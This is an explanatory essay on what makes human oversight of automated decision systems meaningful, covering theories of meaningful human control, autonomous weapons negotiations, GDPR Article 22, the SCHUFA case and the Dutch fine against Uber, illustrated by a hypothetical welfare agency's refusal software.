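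Organisations could also use the phrase to excuse not reviewing individual cases. The welfare agency might let its software refuse 30,000 claims a month without anyone reading them, and tell critics that its board remains in command. The expert group's wording would help the agency, because the group accepted that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and said only that command "can include" the ability to override.

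More specific duties would answer much of the complaint about vagueness. A rule could require the agency to name the person who may suspend the software, record why it adopted the software, set an error rate at which it would stop using it, and show what it changed after the last review. An inspector could check all of these. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* contains some questions of this kind, such as whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have had specific training, but organisations use it to assess themselves. A human-in-the-loop rule is easier to enforce because an inspector can check a log for decisions that took effect without a signature, although the log can't establish whether the person who signed had thought about the claim.

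The expert group partly answered the worry about excuses. It wrote that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. An agency that gave up case review would therefore have to do more of both. But the guidelines are voluntary, and this principle doesn't specify how much testing would make up for a missing reviewer. The objection is therefore a good reason not to accept human-in-command as a substitute for case review when a refusal can leave someone unable to pay their rent, but a weak reason against requiring both, because even careful caseworkers cannot withdraw the software.

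### Is there really a loop?

Ben Wilson and colleagues, in *Humanwashing*, object to the loop metaphor. They point out that in robotics the loop was a real circuit. Sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions to the machine's moving parts, and engineers could extend the circuit to include a human operator. A decision about a benefit claim has no comparable circuit, because information arrives from the claimant, the employer and the agency's records, and the outcome does not routinely go back to all of them.

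They add that "in the loop" has two meanings that are easily confused. A colleague who is kept in the loop receives information and doesn't normally have to act on it, whereas a control loop exists to produce action. An agency could therefore describe its staff as in the loop when it only sends them a weekly report.

Other recent papers show that "human-in-the-loop" has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises serious actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. According to *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), many systems with this label are actually AI-in-the-loop, because a person makes the decisions and the software only advises. That paper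 applies the term to people who supervise a system, validate its outputs or take over difficult cases, which covers both gates and switches.

Baum and Laux agree that the spatial metaphor obscures more than it reveals, but their definitions do not depend on it. Even if a process contains no loop, one can ask whether its decisions would go out without a person. Wilson and colleagues want people to ask when a person can intervene, what that person can see, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. Knowing whether decisions would go out without a person helps with the first of these questions. Calling somebody a gate or a switch is useful for describing a design, but it does not answer the other two questions or show that the design works.

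Wilson and colleagues may also go too far in denying that decision systems have loops. They accept that interactive machine learning has one, where human feedback improves a model, but note that its purpose is learning, not oversight. The welfare agency could have a slower loop if it used the software, inspected the results, adjusted the software and used it again. Auditors and board members take part in this cycle, and so do caseworkers if the agency collects their overrides and acts on them. Claimants usually don't. Wilson and colleagues observe that people rarely describe those affected by a decision as "in the loop", although the woman with the back wages could have explained the unusual payment immediately if asked.

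## What makes human control meaningful?

Meaningful human control is the idea that a system's behaviour should respond to human reasons and that someone can fairly be held responsible for it. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed it in 2013, and the security researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre analysed it in 2015. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) quote the group's principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them.

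The word "meaningful" is there because an operator can be present and still control very little. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* says that armed forces commonly require only that an operator be "in the kill chain", but that this operator often has little time, incomplete information and a display that can bias their judgment. Supporters of meaningful human control want more than this, and War on the Rocks describes a drone system they admire, in which a person draws the area to search, confirms the target and then accepts the plan of attack.

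AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The parties chose "elaborate" after some countries objected to "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for a binding treaty, so the parties left the legal form open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted this and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

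### Tracking human reasons

Policymakers and engineers had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers in Delft, tried to develop one that would also cover self-driving cars and automated decisions based on machine learning.

They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, people have the control that responsibility requires if the process that led to their action responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see somebody in the street who needs help, recognise the reason to go out, and still be unable to. The agoraphobic person's mind causes their behaviour, but it doesn't respond well enough to that reason.

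Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. Their first condition for meaningful human control, tracking, requires the whole process to respond to relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. Had those reasons or facts been different, the system would have behaved differently. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* stresses that this control depends mainly on alignment with people's reasons, rather than on a causal link between a controller and a machine.

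A system can give correct answers without tracking the right thing. One image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies labelled new pictures correctly, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The software that refused the woman with the back wages has a similar fault. Suppose legislators created income support for people whose regular income is low. Tracking then requires that the agency would refuse her claim if she did not qualify and pay it if she did. The software fails the second condition, despite being 98% accurate across all claims, because it responds to the size of one month's payment instead of her regular income.

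The agency could still meet the condition, because the "system" includes the staff and procedures around the software. A caseworker who reads the payslip and corrects the result would restore the link to the legislators' reasons. Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The agency could require employers to report back wages under a separate code, so the software never has to interpret an ambiguous payment.

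The reasons must be human, but they can belong to designers, legislators or policymakers rather than the operator. Software that applies the income rule can therefore be under human control even if the caseworker dislikes the rule. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, in order to gain an advantage, is in control of it and culpable. A minister who chose benefits software and knew that the software would deny support to people entitled to it would also be in control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence and regard meaningful human control as necessary for a good system, but not sufficient.

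### Tracing responsibility to a person

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. We already trace responsibility this way when a drunk driver crashes. The driver may have been incapable of driving safely at that moment, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. With complex systems, responsibility can trace back to a different person.

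A responsibility gap can arise when the people who understand a system's limits are not the people who accept responsibility for its use. In one example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The welfare agency could fall into the same gap. The supplier's engineers know that the software counts back wages as salary, but assume that caseworkers correct it. The agency's director accepts responsibility for every refusal, but believes that the software handles unusual payments correctly. The agency could close this gap by telling the director about the flaw, but not by merely naming the director in a policy document.

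Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. Pilots should check that a cockpit system will let them do what they ought to, and designers should make that check possible. A new reviewer at the agency should therefore be able to find out what the software counts as income. If the supplier keeps this secret, as SCHUFA did with its factors and weights, the supplier may be responsible for the resulting errors instead of the reviewer.

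### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when a particular person can reduce a system's risks. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. In their view, an effective overseer needs exactly four things: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Four imaginary reviewers of the back-wages claim each lack just one of these.

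| Condition | What it requires | A reviewer who lacks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | She spots the back wages and rejects the refusal, but the software sends the letter anyway |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know how to avert it | He can reverse any refusal and wants to get it right, but his screen shows only the score of 0.35 |
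| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and follow it through | She has read the payslip and means to reverse the refusal, but after two nights without sleep she nods off before entering the change |
| Fitting intentions | The will to do the job properly | He knows the refusal is wrong and could reverse it, but approves it to meet his target for closed files |

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and an effective overseer also has fitting intentions. By this standard, only the man chasing his target is clearly to blame for the refusal. The woman with the dead button and the man with the bare score are not, although a manager who treated every signature as acceptance of responsibility would blame them equally. Whether the sleepless reviewer is to blame depends on why she was awake, just as the drunk driver's blame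 depends on the decision to drink.

In practice, the conditions affect one another. Sterz and colleagues point out that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders and they stop noticing risks. Having to justify decisions may make reviewers more attentive. But if only overrides require a report, a reviewer who has no good explanation for one may let a known error stand.

*Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that people without a meaningful choice feel less knowledgeable, and see a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than those who have one. These feelings don't settle who is responsible, since an official can feel blameless after ignoring a clear warning. They still matter for tracing, because an overseer who feels no connection to an outcome is unlikely to recognise their responsibility for it.

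Intentions also depend on the design of the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the system reached its grades, contact with other overseers and a chance to contribute meaningfully. Four workshop groups are too few to show how common these reactions are, but a welfare agency should not count on its staff to remain conscientious if it gives them only an "approve" button.

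### From one overseer to an organisation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that spreads oversight over several people. The framework separates a task layer, where people and software do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. One person can belong to both. A caseworker who decides claims with the software's help is in the task layer, and enters the oversight layer when correcting the software or reporting a fault. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both this paper and the earlier one on the four conditions, so the newer paper extends the earlier one but does not independently confirm it.

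Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer often needs at least three parts. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight involves looking for patterns across many outputs and may lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight involves enforcing laws and contracts. At the welfare agency, these roles might go to a reviewer, an auditor and a compliance officer who can require the supplier to fix a fault.

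The framework also breaks knowledge and power into smaller parts. Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible. The payslip might be missing from the file, or it might be on page 40, where the reviewer misses it. The reviewer might also see it and misunderstand it. Even if the reviewer understands it, intervening may not be feasible when a correction takes an hour of paperwork and hundreds of files are waiting. These failures need different fixes, and training reviewers would address only some of them.

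Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it makes harm rarer and less severe, but their trial only showed that the template can reveal a flaw on paper. It did not measure whether organisations that use the template cause less harm.

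### Control with nobody on the individual case

A system can satisfy the tracking condition even if no person looks at the individual decision. In the weapons debate, Peter Asaro and others insist that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda replied that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the person in control doesn't have to be close to the attack in time or space, but doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand what the weapon can do. Nathan Wood also argues that limits set beforehand can keep responsibility clear when weapons attack without human input or oversight at the time.

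Suppose the welfare agency lets software decide simple claims alone. It has tested the software thoroughly, sends every claim involving irregular income to a caseworker, and has a director who understands the remaining flaws and accepts responsibility for them. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the simple claims could be under meaningful human control although nobody reads them. Sterz and colleagues would ask who oversees the system. They count adjusting parameters and later reversing faulty decisions as oversight, so the director might qualify as overseer of the system in general. But the director does not know about a wrongful refusal sent tonight, and so cannot be effective against that particular risk.

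Conversely, a reviewer can be an effective overseer even if the agency as a whole does not track the legislators' reasons. She might meet all four conditions for her own 1,000 files while her 99 colleagues see only scores.

The accounts also disagree about bad motives. The minister who deliberately chooses unjust software has meaningful control of it in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, but Sterz and colleagues would consider the minister an ineffective overseer, because the minister's intentions do not fit the role. The accounts differ because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mainly want to know whose reasons a system follows and who is accountable for it, while Sterz and colleagues want to know whether a person is likely to reduce its risks. A claimant who has lost her income could reasonably want both someone who is accountable for the system and an overseer who is likely to reduce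 its risks.

### Compliance, dignity and responsibility

Linda Eggert's 2024 chapter *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'* raised problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility with lethal systems. The paper *Humanwashing* finds the same three problems in healthcare, finance, vehicles and aviation. They correspond to long-standing objections to autonomous weapons, and each challenges a different part of the theories above.

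Human control does not guarantee that a system complies with the law. A weapon may be unable to tell a civilian from a fighter, and the commander who controls it may knowingly break the law. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* adds that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only that weapons comply with existing rules. Even if a welfare agency judged its software only by how many decisions were correct, it would need someone to count them and notice when the software drifts, with the power to change it. But if the software made fewer wrongful refusals than caseworkers did, accuracy alone would be a poor argument for assigning a caseworker to each file.

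The dignity objection is that some decisions are wrong for a machine to make, however well it makes them. The Holy See has taken this view of decisions about life and death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the related claim that delegating a decision to a machine automatically removes human responsibility for it. This mostly does not answer the dignity objection, since someone can be responsible for treating a person disrespectfully. The objection is weaker for a benefit claim than for a killing, but it still applies. A claimant whom nobody heard may feel wronged even if the refusal was correct, and a reviewer could meet all four conditions without ever speaking to her.

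*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) illustrates the responsibility problem with a case adapted from Baum and others. Herbert, an HR executive, has the final say on hiring. He rejects an applicant named April on the recommendation of an accredited system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't, and he cannot see how it reached its recommendation. He had the power to hire April, yet blaming him for the discrimination seems unfair, and he can't explain the decision to her.

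Tracing directs attention to people involved earlier, such as whoever built or accredited the system. This works if one of them understood the system and accepted responsibility for it. If nobody did, the theory implies that the system was never under meaningful human control. That is a good reason not to deploy it, but April still has nobody to hold responsible once the harm is done.

### Does "meaningful" hide disagreement?

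States have endorsed a guiding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that the consensus goes no further, and that even supporters of meaningful human control have not settled what it requires. People who want an operator to approve every attack can support the same wording as people who want only careful planning. The Modern War Institute calls "meaningful human control" a "loaded political concept".

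Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of terms such as "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions as an essential feature of their definition. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for software that ranks university applicants, it might be enough that a person can disregard the ranking. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an overseer need only be effective enough for the context. This is a fair defence of a general definition, but it doesn't help an agency decide whether reviewers get two minutes or twenty for each file. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough, so until someone sets a threshold for a particular use, the agency can declare its own arrangements sufficient.

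Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more open about where people will disagree. Their theory requires somebody to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them, and they acknowledge that people will dispute both questions on moral grounds. If an agency wrote down its answers, critics would at least have something specific to challenge.

Kozlovski's own objection is that the relevant reasons often do not determine a single answer. Two patients may both have strong claims to a donated organ, with neither claim better and the two not exactly equal. A system that must track the balance of reasons then has no single correct output. If its designers give every reason a numerical weight, they may produce a precise ranking that the reasons do not support. The problem also weakens tracing, since a doctor who can say only that the system chose patient A because of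 her age has not explained why her age mattered more than everything in patient B's favour.

This objection is stronger for some decisions than others. The woman's income claim has a correct answer, because the rules either count back wages as regular income or they don't. There may be no correct answer about which of two families should get the last emergency grant. Kozlovski suggests that systems could detect such cases and pass them to a person, though this would help little if such cases are very common. The person couldn't find a correct answer either, but could make the choice openly and take responsibility for it.

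### Can a reviewer who never overrides be in control?

A reviewer who has never overridden an output could still be in control, because control depends on what the reviewer would do if a wrong output appeared. Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports this view because it focuses on how the actual decision process is disposed to respond to reasons, and a process can have that disposition without ever needing to show it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* gives much the same reason for valuing a supervisor who watches without intervening.

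At the imaginary agency, however, a long record without overrides would be suspicious. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the errors fall at random, the chance that a reviewer sees no errors in 20 files is about two in three (0.98^20). Over 300 files, it falls to about 1 in 430, so a reviewer who has approved all 300 has almost certainly approved some wrong decisions.

That result does not show which condition is missing. The reviewer may never open the files, may lack the payslips, or may see the errors and keep quiet to avoid writing a report. The agency could learn more by mixing in test files with known errors and asking the reviewer to explain each approval. A reviewer who catches the planted errors has shown the right disposition, whatever their override rate on real claims. If the reviewer approves all the test files, the agency could remove that reviewer without changing any decision.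 The system might still be under meaningful human control in the Delft philosophers' sense, but only because of other people, such as a director who understands its flaws.

More accurate software makes it harder to tell from override records whether human control is meaningful. If the software made one error in 100,000 claims, a reviewer who read 1,000 files a month would see an error about once every eight years. A reviewer who caught every error would therefore rarely override the software, and a reviewer who had stopped reading the files would have a similar record.

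## When does EU data protection law treat a decision as made by a person?

EU data protection law treats a decision as made by a person only if somebody had a real influence on the outcome before it took effect. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that employs reviewers may fall outside it. Regulators and courts then have to determine whether those reviewers were still reading the files and exercising judgment.

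### What Article 22 restricts

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. A legal effect changes somebody's rights or contractual status, as when an agency refuses a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Most targeted advertising does not have effects this significant.

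The article gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which left it unclear whether they must invoke the right before it protects them. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition, and the CJEU agreed in the SCHUFA case. The imaginary welfare agency therefore needs an exception before it sends its first automated refusal. If claimants had to invoke the right, the agency could automate its refusals until somebody objected.

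An organisation may fully automate a decision under three exceptions: if automation is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. As an example of necessity, the regulators describe an employer with so many applications that staff could not practically identify suitable candidates unless software first removed the irrelevant ones. Consent would be a poor basis for the welfare agency, since a claimant who needs the money to pay her rent has little freedom to refuse.

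An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to fully automate a decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A welfare agency would more likely rely on a law, which must itself contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble recommends that these include human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A disability benefit claim usually involves health data, so an agency would need explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest to automate the decision fully.

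Rijo traces the idea to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended it to other decisions that evaluated a person, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive allowed automated decisions about contracts if the person got what they had asked for or could put their point of view. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, added the exception for consent, the right to human intervention and the condition that automation be "necessary" for the contract. The EU institutions are now arguing about that last condition.

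### Before the decision and after it

A decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR when a person weighs the case before the decision is made. A person who reviews the case only afterwards, on request, provides a safeguard, but the decision remains solely automated.

| | Involvement before the decision | Intervention on request |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases a person sees | All of them | Those in which the affected person asks |
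| What the person works from | The file | The file and whatever the affected person adds |
| Legal consequence | Article 22 does not apply | Article 22 applies, and the decision still needs an exception |

At the welfare agency, the software refuses 30,000 claims a month, 300 of them because it misreads back wages. Suppose the agency fully automates refusals and 5% of refused claimants ask for a person to review the decision. Staff then review 1,500 claims, which on average include only 15 of the 300 wrongful refusals. Those 15 claimants have a good chance of getting the decision reversed because they can explain the unusual payment, but the other 285 stay refused. If caseworkers reviewed every refusal in advance, they would see all 300 files, but without the claimants' explanations.

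Letting people appeal to a human does not make the original decision a human one, although organisations sometimes cite their appeals process as evidence that people make their decisions. If software locks a driver out on Monday and an employee restores the account on Friday, the driver has still lost four days' income to a solely automated decision. The appeal might satisfy one of the safeguards, but the company would also have to show that an exception allowed the Monday decision.

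### The regulators' test

The main test comes from guidelines on automated decisions by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national privacy regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Working Party adopted the guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and the EDPB endorsed them that May. Under the guidelines, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

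Much of this resembles the conditions for effective oversight set out by Sterz and colleagues. Authority is a form of causal power, while competence and access to the data are part of what they call epistemic access. A caseworker who can only forward objections to a supervisor lacks causal power, and one whose screen shows only the score of 0.35 lacks epistemic access. The guidelines have no separate condition for a reviewer who is exhausted, or who has a target to meet and approves what the software recommends, so regulators have to rely on the phrase "token gesture" in such cases.

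The test also sets no minimum time for each file and no override rate below which review becomes suspect. That is sensible, because a reviewer can check a simple income claim faster than a fraud accusation, and an accurate system gives reviewers little to change. But without such thresholds, an organisation can describe almost any staffed process as meaningful until somebody examines how the staff work. The guidelines do ask organisations to record in their data protection impact assessments how far people are involved and at what stage, which an inspector can compare with practice.

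### The Dutch guidance of July 2025

In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published more practical guidance on meaningful human intervention. The guidance groups the relevant factors under four headings: people, technology and design, process, and governance. It is not legally binding, but it has influence outside the Netherlands because the authority leads cross-border cases against companies with their European headquarters in the country, including Uber.

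The "people" heading covers whether reviewers are able to disagree with the system. They need to know the subject, understand some of what the software can get wrong, and have the authority to depart from its output. Formal authority may not be enough if reviewers have to justify overrides but not approvals.

Technology and design covers what reviewers see and how the software presents it. Suppose the agency's screen opens with "refuse" in red and puts the payslip behind two menus. A reviewer could still find the back wages, but the design makes it easier to agree with the software. The agency could instead show the documents first and reveal the recommendation only after the reviewer has recorded a provisional view, though this would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

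Process concerns when the review happens, how long it may take and what reviewers can do during it. If ten caseworkers check 30,000 refusals a month, each has to check about 150 files per working day, which leaves about three minutes a file. That may be enough time to read one payslip, but not to phone an employer about an odd payment. Even a competent reviewer can't consider all the relevant data if they have no way to ask for missing information before the deadline.

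Under the governance heading, the organisation is responsible for whether review works. It has to assign the task, train the reviewers, check what they do and respond when the system changes. If a supplier's update causes the system to misclassify a new kind of payment, a reviewer trained on the old version may not know to look for the error. Part of the duty therefore moves from the caseworker to the managers who set staffing levels.

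The four headings help an inspector focus on things an organisation can document, such as workloads, screen designs and training. They don't specify how a strong score on one should offset a weak score on another. Well-trained caseworkers with three minutes per file and untrained ones with half an hour might both fail, for different reasons, and the authority or a court would have to judge each arrangement as a whole.

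### When a score is the decision

The Working Party's test concerns the person who signs the decision. In SCHUFA (case C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the CJEU examined an earlier step, the credit score behind the lender's refusal. It held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

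The Court found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the score. It also held that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and so automated, and that the score significantly affected the applicant because a poor one almost always led to refusal.

After the judgment, a credit agency in SCHUFA's position needs its own exception. Most of the people it scores have no contract with it and have not consented, so it would normally have to rely on a national law. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring was compatible with the GDPR, and the CJEU left that question for the German court to assess.

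The ruling also makes a scoring company's legal position depend on its customers' behaviour. If two banks each receive 1,000 insufficient scores, one might refuse 980 of the applicants, while the other looks at their income and savings and refuses 600. The same score is probably a decision in the first case but may not be in the second. The Court did not say where the line falls between these cases, and a scoring company may not know how often each customer follows its scores.

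In a later case, C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU required organisations to explain to the person the procedure and principles they actually applied, Rijo reports. An organisation that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must submit it to the competent authority or court, which then decides. It may not simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA had done when asked about its factors and weights. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information.

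### Symbolic review at Uber

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It had to consider how carefully people had reviewed automated decisions, whereas the CJEU did not have to judge a bank employee's review of a file in SCHUFA.

Uber had accused some of the drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts. It said that software had only flagged suspicious activity, and that specialist employees in Kraków had then investigated and decided. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found too little evidence that the employees' contribution had been much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

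The court found that Uber had not shown that the people who looked at the drivers' cases had decided anything. Uber lost partly because it failed to describe its staff, so the Working Party's requirement that reviewers be competent affected the outcome. A company that relies on human review to avoid Article 22 therefore needs evidence of who the reviewers were, what they knew and what they did.

The Ola ruling was mainly about information. The court ordered the company to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in automated decisions. Such an order helps drivers earlier than the deactivation ruling does, because a driver who does not know that a fraud score exists is unlikely to ask whether a person checked it.

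### The €825 million fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty ever issued under European privacy law. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

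The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The French regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that the same drivers' complaints had already led to fines in 2023 and 2024. The figure of 171 counts only the drivers who complained, and the Dutch regulator has not published how many drivers the software deactivated.

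Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a person should have looked at these decisions first. By that account, the failure came before the decision, so an appeals process would not have fixed it. Rijo calculates that the fine is about 46% of the legal maximum of 4% of worldwide annual turnover, which for Uber is roughly €1.78 billion. The authority did not say how much of the fine was for the automated decisions and how much for the lack of information.

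Uber disagreed with the decision and the fine. In a statement reported by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It also said it took decisions about drivers' earnings extremely seriously, and mentioned human reviews, robust safeguards and drivers' opportunity to appeal.

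The first part of this defence has some support, since the authority accepts that Uber has stopped the violations. That might support a smaller fine, but it does not show that the earlier conduct was lawful. The second part depends on what the human reviews involve and when they happen. Reviews before deactivation could take today's decisions outside Article 22, but appeals afterwards could not. Uber has appealed against the fine, and in October 2026 the EDPB recorded that there was no final court decision.

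The fine is weaker evidence of what counts as meaningful review than the 2023 ruling is, because the authority found that no person was involved in the deactivations. That made the case simple under Article 22, and the authority did not have to decide how much human attention would have been enough.

### Is Article 22 hard to enforce?

A letter refusing an application usually doesn't describe how the organisation reached its decision. Rijo observes that most people discover an automated decision by using their right of access to their data, and many will never think of doing so. If an applicant does ask, the organisation can answer that an employee approved the refusal. The organisation also holds the evidence about that employee's workload, what they saw on screen and their working habits.

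Enforcement is also slow. The Dutch authority fined Uber eight years after the conduct began and four years after it ended, and the fine does not compensate a driver who lost their income in 2018.

A further difficulty is that Article 22 applies fully or not at all, so an organisation can avoid all its requirements by adding just enough human involvement. Suppose the welfare agency's caseworkers spend three minutes on each refusal and a court considers that sufficient. The woman with the back wages then has no right under Article 22 to human intervention or to contest the result, although other laws may allow an appeal. She might have been better off if the refusal had been fully automated and a person had then reviewed it carefully.

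Defenders of Article 22 can reply that the courts have made it harder to evade. Because the article is a prohibition, a regulator can act without waiting for each affected person to invoke it. The SCHUFA judgment stopped scoring companies from avoiding the rule by leaving the last step to a customer who almost always follows the score. The Amsterdam court ruled against the company that could not substantiate its reviewers' role, so keeping poor records is now a risk. The judgment on trade secrets makes it harder for an organisation to withhold its reasoning, and a fine of €825 million gives large companies a financial reason to comply.

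This reply is convincing when nobody looks at a case or when an organisation follows a score almost automatically, but less so for the agency whose staff spend three minutes on each file. Of these cases, only the Uber deactivation ruling examined the quality of the reviewers' work, and Uber told the court very little about it. A company with training certificates, written instructions and a log of signatures would be harder to challenge, even if its reviewers rarely disagreed with the software.

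Regulators could ask for better evidence than signatures, such as system logs, which may show how long each file stayed open and whether the reviewer opened the payslip. If caseworkers approved thousands of refusals without opening any documents, the agency could hardly claim that they had considered all the relevant data. But someone has to prompt the inspection. The French drivers had an organisation that collected 171 complaints and took them to a regulator, while a person whose bank has refused one loan seldom has that kind of help.

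### The proposed change to Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR had not changed by early December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The part of the package that postponed deadlines in the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are still only a proposal.

The Commission wanted to replace Article 22's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement of the conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also have made the contract exception easier to use, by providing that automation can be "necessary" even if a person could have made the decision.

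EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objected that the proposal would make it easier to automate decisions about individuals. The Commission said the package would preserve existing standards of protection.

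The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, moved away from the first change early on. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a draft compromise that appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22. The Council presidency's note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

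The preamble kept the second change. Under the May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. If several automated solutions were equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive. The presidency's note of 11 June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further changes to the article or this part of the preamble.

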